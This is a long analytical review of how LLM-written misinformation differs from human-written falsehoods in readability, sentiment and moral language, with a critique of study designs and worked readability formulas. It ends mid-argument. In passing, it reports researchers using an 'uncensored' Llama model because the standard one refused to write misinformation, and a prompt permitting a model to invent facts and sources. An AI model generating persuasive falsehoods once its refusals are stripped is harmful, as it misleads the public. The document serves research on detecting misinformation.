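# How LLM-generated misinformation differs from human-written misinformation in readability, emotional appeal and moral framing

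## What is compared, and where the idea of a fingerprint comes from

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the people who write or share it. Disinformation is the narrower term for misinformation meant to deceive. Until recently, people wrote nearly all misinformation. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text that write by predicting the next word or word fragment, can now state false claims as fluently as true ones. Researchers have therefore begun to collect false or disputed claims written by people, generate counterparts with a model, and measure how the two sets differ in style.

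The human-written claims in such a comparison often come from fact-checking sites. Each article on PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, presents a claim with its background, evidence and sources, then gives a verdict on a six-step scale from "True" down to "Pants on Fire". For *MPCG*, Chong, Tang and Tung (2025) collected 22,408 of these articles. Of the claims they covered, 13,527 received one of the three lowest verdicts and only 2,263 were rated "True". Fact-checkers presumably pick claims that somebody already doubts, so even the true ones are unrepresentative of what people say in public.

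Three properties of the wording matter here. Readability is how easy or hard a text is to read, which researchers usually estimate from the length of its words and sentences. Emotional appeal in this literature mostly means sentiment, that is, whether the wording is positive, neutral or negative; how intense the feeling is is a separate matter. Moral framing is the use of language about right and wrong, such as talk of harm, cheating, betrayal or disrespect for authority. An invented claim about a village pond, false in both versions, can vary in all three:

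> Municipal observations indicate that amplified musical performances reduce the sleeping duration of resident waterfowl.

> That cruel band robs our poor ducks of their sleep, and it is a shameful betrayal.

The two sentences are of similar length and make the same claim. The first is much harder to read because its words are long, and its tone is neutral. The second is easy to read, negative in tone and full of moral accusation. "Cruel" counts as both a negative word and a moral one, so emotional tone and moral framing often overlap in practice, although they are separate properties. Researchers call a profile of such measurable features a fingerprint when they think it distinguishes a particular kind of text.

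### False against true, machine against human

The word "fingerprint" covers two comparisons. One is between false and true text, both written by people. The other is between machine-written and human-written text, ideally making the same false claim. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2019) distinguishes between them, noting that stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, has been used both to identify who or what produced a text and to detect misinformation written by people.

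A method that uses style to identify who wrote an article may still be poor at judging whether the article is true. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which style separated hyperpartisan from mainstream articles fairly well, with an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) of 0.78. The same approach scored only 0.46 at separating fake news from real.

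Comparisons of true and false news are easily confused with comparisons of human and LLM writing. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) reports an experiment that used 20 articles about South Africa, some true and the rest fake news from an LLM. The true articles were slightly easier to read, at 33.7 against 31.4 on a scale where higher means easier, and much more positive, with an average sentiment score of 16.7 against −2.7. Because the two groups differed in both truth and authorship, the experiment cannot show whether the gap in tone came from falsehood, LLM authorship or just the choice of stories.

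### The 2022 fingerprint study

The idea that misinformation has a fingerprint comes from comparing false text with true text. In *The fingerprints of misinformation*, Carrasco-Farré (2022) used 92,112 news articles to compare reliable news with six kinds of misinformation: clickbait, conspiracy theories, fake news, hate speech, junk science and rumours. On average, the misinformation was 3% easier to read and 15% less lexically diverse, meaning it used a narrower range of words. It was also ten times more negative and relied 37% more on moral language.

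In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Carrasco-Farré explains the differences in terms of attention. He argues that people mostly use social media outside work and avoid effort there, so simple text spreads further. So does text that stirs emotion or suggests that some outsider threatens the reader's nation, religion or gender. Reliable outlets stay neutral because they follow a norm of objectivity, though he warns that they are tempted to copy unreliable ones to get clicks.

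The averages for each kind of source are more uneven than one would expect from the four percentages. In the table, higher numbers mean harder text, a wider vocabulary, more positive wording and more moral language.

| Kind of source | School grade needed | Vocabulary spread | Sentiment | Moral language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable news | 12.96 | 174 | −0.19 | 3.12 |
| Junk science | 13.94 | 164 | +2.52 | 3.87 |
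| Hate speech | 12.97 | 144 | −6.01 | 4.41 |
| Clickbait | 12.40 | 155 | −3.09 | 4.38 |
| Conspiracy theories | 12.39 | 144 | −3.41 | 4.44 |
| Rumours | 12.37 | 141 | +0.86 | 3.97 |
| Fake news | 11.25 | 143 | −3.51 | 4.66 |

The 3% advantage in readability is about four tenths of a school grade. Fake news in the narrow sense, from sites that fabricate or grossly distort stories, is clearly easier to read than the newspapers. Hate speech is as difficult as the newspapers, and junk science is a full grade harder. Carrasco-Farré told general readers in *How to spot fake news on your social networks* that "almost all types" of misinformation have a simpler grammatical structure than reliable news, but by these averages four of the six types do.

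A regression on the same data predicts an article's category from its features. As the grade level rises from about 7 to 22, the predicted chance that an article is fake news falls from 37% to 2%, while the chance that it is junk science rises from 6% to 46%. The chance that it is reliable news stays at 1.5%. In this collection, readability distinguishes between kinds of misinformation but is almost no help in telling misinformation from reliable news.

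The claim that fake news is "ten times more negative" than reliable news also needs care. The sentiment score adds up the values of the positive and negative words in an article. Reliable news averaged −0.19, with a confidence interval from −0.84 to 0.45, so the true average could be zero, which makes a ratio based on it close to meaningless. Fake news scored about three points lower, a gap that one strongly negative word could produce in an article of several hundred words. Junk science and rumours were more positive than the newspapers.

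The results for vocabulary and moral language look more consistent, since all six kinds of misinformation differ from reliable news in the same direction. But the main moral score multiplies the rate of moral words by the rate of negative words, so it partly measures negativity again.

Another problem is that crowdsourced participants labelled whole websites, and each article was given its site's label. One of their six steps was to look for heavy use of capitals and hyperbolic wording, so a later finding of emotional language is partly circular. All 1,743 reliable articles came from *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Guardian*, so some of the fingerprint may be the house style of those newspapers.

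Carrasco-Farré defends labelling whole sites because the method scales and because intent to mislead is easier to see in a source than in a single article. Goel, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, object that such labels hide how people can use articles from mainstream outlets to promote misleading narratives. The defence is reasonable for a study of publishers, but weaker for a study of whether a particular false claim sounds different from a true one.

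### How well the fingerprint holds up elsewhere

Earlier research on deception in online messages, reviewed in *Which linguistic cues make people fall for fake news?* (2023), similarly found that deceivers write less complex messages with more emotion words. In *This Just In*, Horne and Adalı (2017) compared fake and real news in three collections. They found that the body text of fake articles was simpler and more repetitive than that of real articles, and closer to satire than to real news.

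The studies disagree, however, about readability. Tavakoli, Alani and Burel (2023), in *On the Readability of Misinformation in Comparison to the Truth*, applied six readability formulas to four datasets: one of full news articles, two of short claims from fact-checking and news sources, and one of claims that annotators wrote for research using Wikipedia. In the first three, false text was slightly but significantly harder to read than true text. Sentences in the false news articles averaged 29 words, compared with 25 in the true ones. Tavakoli and colleagues say this contradicts the 2022 result and note that the earlier study used only one dataset.

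Tavakoli and colleagues balanced the true and false short claims by source so that one outlet's style could not drive the result. They could not do the same for the full articles because they had no source information. In the fourth dataset, unlike the others, true claims were harder to read than false ones. They set this dataset aside as artificial because a limited number of experts had produced it in a laboratory setting. That is fair for a study of the web, but the result also suggests that the way someone produces falsehoods can reverse the difference, which matters a good deal when a machine produces them.

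Health misinformation offers a more extreme case. Sikosana, Maudsley-Barton and Ajao (2025), in *Linguistic patterns in pandemic-related content*, compared 7,588 COVID-19 posts that fact-checking organisations had identified as false with 10,700 general posts about the disease. The false posts were harder to read (grade 15.5 against 11.1), used words such as "panic" and "crisis" about two and a half times as often, and contained hardly any exclamation marks. Sikosana and colleagues interpret this as imitating scientific authority while appealing to fear, but they caution that the two collections came from different sources and that some of the gap may come from how the posts were collected. The general posts also mixed fact, opinion and chatter, so this is only loosely a comparison of false with true.

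The most likely explanation for these conflicting results is that findings on readability depend on what the misinformation is compared with. For example, fabricated stories look simple next to broadsheet articles, while false medical claims can look dense next to ordinary tweets.

Evidence on emotion is more consistent. The American Psychological Association (APA) report *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* cites a systematic review in which 14 of 15 studies found more emotional argument and rhetoric in health misinformation than in factual information. It also cites an analysis of over 125,000 true and false stories on Twitter, in which the false ones drew more surprise, fear and disgust. The Twitter analysis measured readers' reactions, which are related to the wording but distinct from it. *Fake News Theories* (Cao, Metzger and Zafarani, 2026) also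 found fake news significantly more negative than real news, as several theories of persuasion predict. Moral language has been tested much less, and the case for it relies heavily on the 2022 study.

None of these features is likely to work as a general test for falsehood. Cao and colleagues ranked ten or so theory-based features by how useful they were for spotting fake news in two datasets, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.17, where 1 would mean the same order. On a third dataset, the publisher's identity accounted for 97% of the importance in their classifier, which they warn may reflect how closely publisher and label go together in such collections. *Identifying Misinformation About Unproven Cancer Treatments on Social Media* reports that linguistic features identified false posts with 60% accuracy in one experiment and 77% in another. A shortlist of the most promising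 features reached 73% accuracy in the second experiment but only 50%, no better than chance, in the first.

### From human falsehoods to machine ones

Later writers have still treated the fingerprint as settled. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* lists greater emotion, lower lexical diversity and easier reading among the general features of misinformation. Even if that is right, misinformation written by LLMs may not share these features. The 2022 explanation depends on the motives and habits of human writers, who want attention and write for readers who avoid effort. A language model has learned from all sorts of text, and it won't necessarily keep a human author's short words or anger when it restates that author's claim. Chong and colleagues are among those who have applied the 2022 measures to LLM-written claims.

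A misinformation filter that has learned to associate falsehood with simple, angry, moralising prose could miss a calm, wordy false claim from a machine. If it instead learns to treat machine style as a sign of falsehood, it will flag accurate text that somebody wrote with an LLM's help.

The link to misuse is less direct, because it depends on how the features affect readers. *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news* reports that emotion plays a causal role in people mistaking fake news for accurate news, so a model that made false claims more emotional might also make them more believable. It is uncertain whether making false claims easier to read would make them more or less believable. Tavakoli and colleagues cite one experiment in which easier-to-read fonts misled more participants, and another in which participants trusted the harder text whether or not it was true.

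## How to build a fair comparison of machine and human falsehoods

In an ideal experiment, a person and a model would each write about the same false claim, for the same readers and at the same length, so that any difference in style came from the author. Real studies fall short because researchers have to choose which human texts to use, what to give the model, how long its text should be, which model to test and what to hold fixed. Each choice can create a difference in style that has little to do with whether a person or a model wrote the text.

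Four studies supply most of the measurements of readability, emotion and moral language, but their designs differ widely. Chong and colleagues had a model restate PolitiFact claims in the personas of a Democrat, a Moderate and a Republican. *Human vs. Machine Deception* by Jaeger, Ibeneye and colleagues (2026) examines false news articles rewritten by ChatGPT. In the Portuguese study, *A linguistic comparison between human- and AI-generated content* by Rodrigues, Sturm and Pinheiro (2026), three models wrote counterparts to true and false news. *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* by Carrasco-Farré (2024) compares arguments written by people with those written by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

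| Study | Human texts | What the model received | Machine texts | Length of machine texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 678 fact-checked claims | The claim, its background and a political role | 10,170 | 20 words requested |
| Rewriting | 500 false articles | The whole article | 500 | Not reported |
| Portuguese | About 200 articles, half of them false | A short summary of the story | About 200 from each of three models | Free |
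| Argument | About 170 arguments on 56 opinion claims | The claim and a style of persuasion | 224 | About 250 words requested |

### The human baseline

Only a third of the human-written originals in the persona study are false. Chong and colleagues merged PolitiFact's six verdicts into three classes, putting "Mostly True" with "Half True", and "Mostly False" with "False" and "Pants on Fire". They then cut the larger classes to the size of the smallest and generated new versions only for the tenth of the claims they had set aside for testing, which left 226 true, 226 half-true and 226 false originals. Equal classes make sense for testing classifiers, which was one of the study's aims. But the style measurements pool all 678 originals, so the human side of the comparison is a set of political claims selected for fact-checking, not a sample of misinformation. Chong and colleagues could easily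 have fixed this by reporting separate figures for the 226 false claims.

Jaeger and colleagues have a cleaner baseline, since all 500 of their original articles are labeled false or misleading. They took the articles from a PolitiFact collection on Kaggle, a data-sharing site, and credit a 2020 paper by Shu and colleagues. *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (Chen and Shu, 2023) credits the same paper for its PolitiFact collection but counts only 270 false articles in it. Jaeger and colleagues may have used a different version, but they do not explain the difference.

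For the Portuguese study, Rodrigues and colleagues narrowed about 63,000 articles down to about 200 that were typical of the main topics. Professional journalists at established outlets wrote the true articles, while the false ones came from less reliable sources, so the two groups of human texts differ in house style as well as in truth. The collection also dates from 2023, when people were already using ChatGPT, so some of the "human" falsehoods might be machine-written. As a check, the researchers picked 20 false articles published before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and found similar language in them. Such checks will matter more as more people write with an LLM's help.

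The argument study has a different problem, because its claims are opinions. Its texts come from Anthropic's 2024 experiment, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. The researchers chose 28 topics on which people tend not to have fixed views and wrote two opposing claims about each. They asked three people to defend each of the 56 claims in about 250 words, with a bonus for the most persuasive writer. No fact-checker could rate as true or false the claim that shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat, for example. The study is good evidence of how a model argues, but only indirect evidence about misinformation.

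Anthropic notes that its writers were not experts in persuasion. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) shows that the skill of the human writers can matter a good deal in short donation appeals. Academically trained writers wrote slightly longer appeals than the model (38.7 words against about 36), while paid lay writers wrote shorter ones (30 words). Testing only one group would have led to the wrong general conclusion about length. The model's appeals were harder to read than either group's, so the readability finding depended less on who the human writers were.

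### What the model receives

"LLM-generated misinformation" covers several quite different things. Chen and Shu sort it into three main types:

- Hallucinated misinformation is unintentional. Somebody asks for a piece of news, and the model fills it with false names, dates or quotations.
- Arbitrary generation means that somebody asks for misinformation and leaves the model to invent it, perhaps within a given subject.
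- Controllable generation starts from an existing text. Paraphrasing keeps the content and changes the wording, while rewriting also aims for a particular style. Open-ended generation expands a sentence or two into an article, and information manipulation turns a true passage into a false one.

Chen and Shu used ChatGPT to generate the machine text and asked ten people to judge news items of all these types. The participants recognised 41% of the human-written false items as false, compared with 38% of the paraphrased items, 24% of the rewritten ones, 21% of the open-ended ones and 10% of the hallucinated news. Readers can't spot a wrong date from the text alone, so the figure for hallucinated news doesn't really measure the effect of style. But the paraphrased, rewritten and open-ended items all started from the same collection of false stories, and their detection rates still differ widely.

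Evidence also suggests that texts written by a model differ in style from texts it only edits. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) measured 14 features of style in about 45,000 human-written and machine-generated texts and 273,420 machine-edited ones. The generated texts used a much more varied vocabulary than the human ones. The edited texts had only a slightly more varied vocabulary than their sources, and their overall style was closer to human writing than to generated text. None of these texts were misinformation, but false articles would probably show the same pattern.

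On that evidence, we should not expect the rewriting study and the Portuguese study to agree. Jaeger and colleagues gave ChatGPT the complete article, so its task was close to editing. Rodrigues and colleagues deliberately withheld the articles and gave their models only a short summary of each story, its purpose (such as reporting or giving instructions) and any evidence it cited. In the argument study, Claude had a position to defend and no human text to work from.

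The persona study does not fit neatly into any of Chen and Shu's types. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), discusses repeated reshaping by role-playing models as a way of manipulating how claims spread, separately from the writing of false text. In the persona study's first round, the model received a claim, the name of the person who made it, background material and a description of a political role, and wrote a new claim from that role's point of view. In the second and third rounds, it also received the earlier versions. The three rounds produced 2,034, 4,068 and 4,068 claims, respectively. These counts fit a design in which every original passes through the three roles in every possible order, giving three new versions in the first round and six in each of the others.

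Another model, GPT-4o-mini, extracted the background material from PolitiFact's articles. Chong and colleagues checked 50 of these extracts and found that nine included statements debunking the claim. A model given a rebuttal might produce a more guarded claim than a real partisan would.

Instructions about style are a more serious problem. Jaeger and colleagues told ChatGPT to keep each article's false claims but change its sentence structure, vocabulary and organisation. Some of the difference between the original articles and ChatGPT's versions must therefore come from the instruction. Researchers could find out how much by having people rewrite the same articles under the same instruction.

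The argument study at least varies the instruction. The model was told to make a generally compelling case in one prompt, to use expert rhetoric in another and to reason logically in a third, while the fourth allowed it to invent facts and sources. The choice of prompt mattered, since Claude's arguments were harder to read than the human ones under every prompt except the one for expert rhetoric. Only the fourth prompt comes close to misinformation, and it has no human counterpart, because the human writers received instructions about length and which side to take but no permission to make things up.

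### Length and format

Many measures of style depend on length. The Flesch-Kincaid grade, an estimate of the US school grade needed to read a text, rises by 0.39 for every word added to the average sentence. Chong and colleagues asked their model for claims of 20 words. A 20-word sentence scores about three grades higher than a 12-word sentence with equally long words, so the requested length alone could make the machine claims look harder to read than shorter originals.

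A 20-word claim also gives readability formulas very little text to measure. *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026) pooled all the writing from each source before calculating its readability, because the traditional formulas are meant for long, continuous text. Averaging over thousands of short claims reduces random error but does not remove a bias that all the claims share.

The argument study handles length best, since people and model had the same target of about 250 words. Rodrigues and colleagues left the length open because real news articles vary, which is reasonable if length is one of the things being compared, and all three models wrote longer false articles than people did. This complicates the comparison of vocabulary, because common words recur as a text gets longer, so the share of different words tends to fall. Jaeger and colleagues included word counts among the features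 for their classifiers but do not report the average length of either set, so readers cannot judge how much of the vocabulary difference comes from length.

Formatting can also reveal whether a person or a model wrote a text. Rodrigues and colleagues stripped the models' texts of titles, place and date lines, headings, bold type and closing notes that the story was fictitious. Jaeger and colleagues mention removing only missing or empty texts. Their human articles may have contained leftovers from web pages, and their machine articles may have had ChatGPT's usual layout. Either would make the two sets easier to tell apart for reasons unrelated to how people and models write falsehoods.

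### The models and their age

The persona study used a single small model, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Chong and colleagues chose it because the standard version often refused the task. They warn that a different uncensored model might give different results. It is also impossible to tell whether the emotional and moral language in the claims came from Llama itself, from the changes that made it uncensored or from the political roles.

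Jaeger and colleagues say only that they used ChatGPT. Many models have run under that name, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. They acknowledge that the patterns they found with one model and one prompt may not hold for AI text in general.

The Portuguese study is stronger here because it used three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. All three differed from human writers in broadly the same ways, although Llama's writing was more emotional and GPT-4o's more neutral. Changing the settings that control how random a model's word choices are made no notable difference. The results are therefore unlikely to be specific to one model.

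Every model these four studies name dates from 2024, and by late 2026 its developer had replaced it. The model in the persona study was small even for its time. Misinformation research has been slow to adopt newer models. *Beyond Belief* (October 2026) still relied on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B for its analysis of style, probably because researchers can run such models on their own machines.

Shan and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could use their 14 features of style to separate human text from machine text, including text from newer models. For seven of the eight openly available models in their main experiment, accuracy was between 92% and 99%. It fell to 82% for Google's Gemini-3-Flash and 79% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which suggests that newer models write more like people, at least on these features. The pattern is not consistent, however. Accuracy was also 79% for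 OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, but 99% for the smaller model from the same release.

Those were ordinary texts such as encyclopedia articles and stories. For misinformation, Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 6,798 false articles in *Many Ways to Be Fake*. GPT-5-mini wrote the first drafts of most of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote some. A third, much smaller model then revised the articles, so their final style comes from a mixture of models. They range from complete inventions to largely accurate reports with a small distortion. But the collection has no human-written counterparts, and Wang and colleagues calculated readability only to check for faulty outputs.

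The four main studies are best read as descriptions of how 2024 models wrote. Newer models probably follow style instructions more closely. If so, the prompt's wording will matter even more than it did in the argument study, and a model's default style will matter less.

### What stays fixed

The rewriting study comes closest to holding the content fixed, because Jaeger and colleagues instructed ChatGPT to keep each false claim and add no new ones. However, they report no check that it did so. Such checks are worthwhile. When two researchers reviewed 480 articles for Wang and colleagues, they found 17 in which the model had corrected the falsehood it was supposed to repeat, seven in which it had refused, and another seven that were labelled as fiction in their own text.

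In the Portuguese study, the machine versions match the human articles only in outline. One human-written article cites a 2015 study by the accounting firm Ernst & Young to claim that Portugal is the fourth most corrupt country in Europe. Llama's version keeps the ranking but credits an unnamed anti-corruption organisation and adds an analysis of data from 27 countries. GPT-4o's version of a true article about chronic diseases includes death statistics that were not in the summary it received. The researchers reviewed the outputs for consistency of format, so some machine articles they count as factual may contain errors.

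The persona study controls content the least. Chong and colleagues used a language model to score how close each new claim was in meaning to its original, and the average was 0.64 out of 1 in the first round and 0.62 in the third. This drift is a result in their study, which simulates how claims change as they spread, but it is a drawback for comparing style. If a claim about the cost of a tax turns into a claim about whether the tax is fair, it will gain moral language because the subject has changed. The number of falsehoods among the new claims is also uncertain, because a second Llama model judged whether they were true.

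A fair comparison needs true and false texts from both people and machines. With only false texts, researchers cannot tell whether a difference is specific to machine-written falsehoods or common to all machine writing. Rodrigues and colleagues included all four combinations in their Portuguese study and found that the main differences between people and models appeared in both true and false news, which suggests that these differences are characteristic of machine writing in general.

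*Beyond Belief* uses no human-written text and instead compares a model's misinformation with neutral text from the same model on the same topic. The false paragraphs averaged between 0.9 and 1.7 vague phrases each, such as "many residents" or "in recent months", while the neutral ones contained none. The analysis was small, with about 20 neutral and 30 false texts for each model and topic, and it counted only phrases on a fixed list. Still, unlike the rewriting study, it can detect a change in a model's style when the content is false.

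The last thing to check is what counts as one observation. Claude wrote 224 arguments, one for each of the 56 claims under each of the four prompts, and three people rated each argument. Carrasco-Farré gives the size of the machine sample as 672, which is the number of ratings. All the word counts he reports are multiples of three, such as 111 uses of "suffering" by Claude and nine by people, so each text seems to have entered the analysis three times. This leaves the averages unchanged but makes the standard errors too small by a factor of about 1.7, so differences that were barely statistically significant may not be real.

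Jaeger and colleagues also treated their 1,000 articles as independent, although each rewrite has a matching original. Comparing each original with its rewrite would have made better use of this pairing.

### A checklist for new studies

- Are the human texts actually false, and how skilled were the people who wrote them?
- Did the model receive a whole text, a summary or just a topic, and did the prompt ask for a particular style?
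- Are the two sets similar in length, and did the researchers remove titles, layout and disclaimers from both?
- Which exact version of which model wrote the texts, and do the results hold for other models and prompts?
- Did anybody check that the machine texts still make the same false claims?
- Are there true texts by people and by the model for comparison?
- Does the analysis count each text only once and take account of matched pairs?

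## Measuring readability

Readability formulas began as a way to predict scores on reading tests. Researchers tested how well people understood a set of passages, then looked for the combination of counts, such as words per sentence, that best predicted the scores (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, 2025).

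The two most important formulas for comparing the readability of human-written and LLM-generated misinformation date from 1975. Kincaid and colleagues derived the Flesch-Kincaid grade for enlisted personnel in the US Navy, and Coleman and Liau designed their index so that a machine could calculate it. Both give a US school grade, so a result of 8 means an average eighth-grader, aged 13 or 14, should be able to follow the text.

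### Two formulas and a worked example

The Flesch-Kincaid grade uses sentence length and syllables:

> grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

The Coleman-Liau index replaces syllables with letters, which software can count without knowing how a word sounds:

> grade = 0.0588 × letters per 100 words − 0.296 × sentences per 100 words − 15.8

Here is a short text to try them on:

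> The town clock is slow. It loses two minutes a week. The mayor has asked a local watchmaker to repair it before the summer festival.

The text has 25 words, three sentences, 36 syllables and 105 letters. That makes 8.33 words per sentence and 1.44 syllables per word, so the Flesch-Kincaid grade is 3.25 + 16.99 − 15.59, or about 4.7. It has 420 letters and 12 sentences per 100 words, so the Coleman-Liau grade is 24.70 − 3.55 − 15.8, or about 5.3. The two grades are similar, and both suggest that a ten-year-old could read the text.

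Now suppose that semicolons replace the first two full stops. The words stay the same, but the text becomes a single sentence.

| Version | Flesch-Kincaid | Coleman-Liau |
|---|---|---|
| Three sentences | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| One sentence with semicolons | 11.2 | 7.7 |

Changing two punctuation marks has added six and a half grades to a text's Flesch-Kincaid score but less than two and a half to its Coleman-Liau score, because Flesch-Kincaid is very sensitive to sentence length. Coleman-Liau depends mostly on word length, and one extra letter per word raises it by almost six grades. The formulas also measure word length differently, since Flesch-Kincaid counts syllables and Coleman-Liau counts letters. For example, "idea" has three syllables and four letters, while "through" has one syllable and seven letters.

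A higher number means harder text on grade scales but easier text on the older Flesch reading ease score, so it helps to check which way a scale runs before comparing studies. Some researchers use "higher readability scores" to mean that a text is harder to read.

### What the comparisons found

Chong and colleagues reported the largest gap in their persona study. The original claims had a median Flesch-Kincaid grade of 9.1, while the model's versions had medians between 14.0 and 14.9. A quarter of the originals scored above 11.9, compared with about three quarters of the generated claims scoring above 12 in every role and round.

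The political role made hardly any difference. Claims written as a Democrat and as a Moderate had the same median in each round (14.0, 14.5 and 14.9), and the Republican median was always within half a grade of it. The cause is therefore probably something the three roles shared, such as the model, the length limit or the background material.

For the argument study, Carrasco-Farré reports an average Flesch-Kincaid grade of 12.16 for arguments written by people and 13.26 for those written by Claude. A gap of 1.1 grades equals either about three more words per sentence or about 23 more syllables in a 250-word text. His 95% confidence interval runs from 0.83 to 1.36 grades. Each text appears to have been counted three times, and widening the interval to allow for this gives roughly 0.6 to 1.6, which still excludes zero.

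The difference from human arguments disappears only under the expert-rhetoric prompt (p = 0.945). If the arguments from that prompt averaged about 12.2, like the human ones, those from the other three prompts must have averaged about 13.6 to produce the overall figure. The same model can evidently write at either level when defending the same claims at the same length.

*MegaFake* (2024) describes a large collection of fake news that language models generated from political and celebrity stories. The human-written fake articles averaged a Flesch-Kincaid grade level of 8.5, and the machine-written ones averaged 11.2.

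Borah, Mihalcea and Pérez-Rosas (2025), in *Persuasion at Play*, used a third formula, the Automated Readability Index, which combines characters per word with words per sentence. The human texts were replies to rumours on Twitter and Reddit, while the LLM texts were short arguments for or against such claims. The LLM texts scored about two grades higher when they supported a claim and one grade higher when they opposed it. Much of this gap could come from comparing casual replies with composed arguments. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) also reports that LLM text was harder to read.

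The rewriting study is the exception. Jaeger and colleagues found that human-written false articles scored higher on Coleman-Liau than ChatGPT's rewrites of the same articles. They show the scores only as a pair of curves, without average grade levels, but the gap must be large, because a random human article scores higher than a random rewrite about 95% of the time.

| Texts compared | Index | People | Models |
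|---|---|---|---|
| Political claims, restated in a role | Flesch-Kincaid (median) | 9.1 | 14.0 to 14.9 |
| Arguments of about 250 words | Flesch-Kincaid (mean) | 12.16 | 13.26 |
| Fake news, generated from existing stories | Flesch-Kincaid (mean) | 8.5 | 11.2 |
| Texts supporting a claim | Automated Readability Index | 9.54 | 11.66 |
| Texts opposing a claim | Automated Readability Index | 9.13 | 10.19 |
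| False articles, rewritten by ChatGPT | Coleman-Liau | Higher | Lower |

Machine-written text usually scores as harder to read than human-written text, but a text's grade level doesn't show whether a machine wrote it. The kind of text matters at least as much as who wrote it. For example, the human-written arguments score at grade 12.16, higher than the machine-written fake news at 11.2.

### Longer sentences or longer words?

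A higher grade can come from longer sentences, longer words or both, and most of these studies do not report which. In the persona study, the 20-word target is the most likely cause. A 20-word sentence at grade 14.0 must have about 1.85 syllables per word. A 12-word sentence with the same syllable rate would score about 10.9. If the original claims were that short, sentence length alone would explain 3.1 of the 4.9 grades between the medians.

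Chong and colleagues do not report how long the originals were. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (2017) describes the best available substitute, an earlier collection of 12,800 PolitiFact statements that averaged 17.9 tokens each. Token counts usually include punctuation, so the typical statement probably had 16 or 17 words.

If the originals in the persona study were similar in length, the length limit explains much less of the gap. Lengthening a sentence from 17.9 words to 20 adds only 0.8 of a grade, and lengthening it from 16 to 20 adds 1.6. The rest of the gap would have to come from longer words, with the model using roughly 0.3 more syllables per word than the original speakers. The main uncertainty is that some PolitiFact statements may contain two or more short sentences, which would make the average sentence shorter than the average statement.

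The prompt also set 20 words as a maximum, although the paper elsewhere describes the task as writing a "20-word claim". The two generated claims printed in full have 17 and 20 words. If the generated claims were often shorter than the limit, their words must have averaged even more syllables to reach grade 14. A 17-word claim, for instance, needs about 1.95 syllables per word.

The longer words may result from language models favouring nouns made from verbs, such as "announcement" in place of "announce". *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025), a survey of 44 studies, cites two that found more of these nouns in machine text. A tight word limit may encourage the habit, since one abstract noun can replace a short clause. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has tested it on the persona study's claims.

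In the fake news collection, sentence length matters more than word length. *MegaFake* reports an average of 15.4 words per sentence in the human articles and 23.1 in the machine ones. That difference adds 3.0 grades, slightly more than the whole gap of 2.7, so the machine articles must have used marginally shorter words (about 1.51 syllables against 1.53).

The two studies agree that machine text is harder to read, but they appear to measure different features of the writing. This fits the wider research on machine writing, most of which isn't about misinformation. Terčon and Dobrovoljc found little consensus on whether models write longer or shorter sentences than people. On word length, one study found longer words in machine text and another found no notable difference. The grade-level formulas are based on sentence and word length, so comparisons that use them are unlikely to all give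 the same result.

### Why the rewriting study goes the other way

The persona study and the rewriting study differ most obviously in format, since the first uses single claims and the second whole articles. Format may well affect the size of the readability gap, but it cannot fully explain the different results, because machine text can also score as harder in longer texts. The fake news collection consists of articles, and its machine texts scored as harder. It credits the same 2020 source for its human articles as the rewriting study does, although it adds a large set of celebrity stories to the political ones. The machine-written arguments of about 250 words also scored as harder.

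For the same reason, the 20-word limit does not resolve the conflict. It can raise the persona study's grades by an amount easily calculated from the formula, but it does not explain why ChatGPT's articles scored as easier to read than their originals.

The choice of index is a more plausible explanation. In the fake news articles, for example, the difference of 7.7 words per sentence adds 3.0 grades on Flesch-Kincaid but only about 0.6 on Coleman-Liau. If the machine's words were also a quarter of a letter shorter on average, its articles would score about 0.8 of a grade lower than the human ones on Coleman-Liau but still about two grades higher on Flesch-Kincaid. ChatGPT's rewrites could therefore score as easier to read on one index and harder on the other.

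The arithmetic shows only that such a reversal is possible. Borah and colleagues also used an index that counts characters, and their machine-generated texts still scored as harder. Jaeger and colleagues calculated the Flesch-Kincaid grade for all 1,000 articles but do not report which set scored higher. They could settle the matter by publishing the average grade for each set, along with the average sentence and word lengths.

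Rewriting could also simplify a text, since a model told to change the vocabulary might replace unusual words with common ones. The argument study shows that prompts can change the grade level, but we don't know whether the rewriting prompt lowered it, because the study that used it had no second prompt for comparison.

Some evidence also suggests that simple rewriting is not the cause. Terčon and Dobrovoljc describe two studies in which detectors of machine-generated text did notably worse when the model had rephrased human writing than when it had written from a title. They take this to mean that rephrased text stays closer to human style. If so, the rewrites should differ only slightly from the originals, but the Coleman-Liau scores of the two groups barely overlap. Either the instruction to change the wording had a strong effect or something else inflated the human scores.

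That something else could be debris. Articles collected automatically from the web often contain leftover addresses, photo captions and words that have run together because a space went missing. Coleman-Liau is unusually vulnerable to this:

- In a 400-word article with typical news vocabulary, one stray web address of 40 letters adds about half a grade.
- If one word in twenty is stuck to its neighbour, the index rises by almost one and a half grades, while Flesch-Kincaid rises by only about half a grade.

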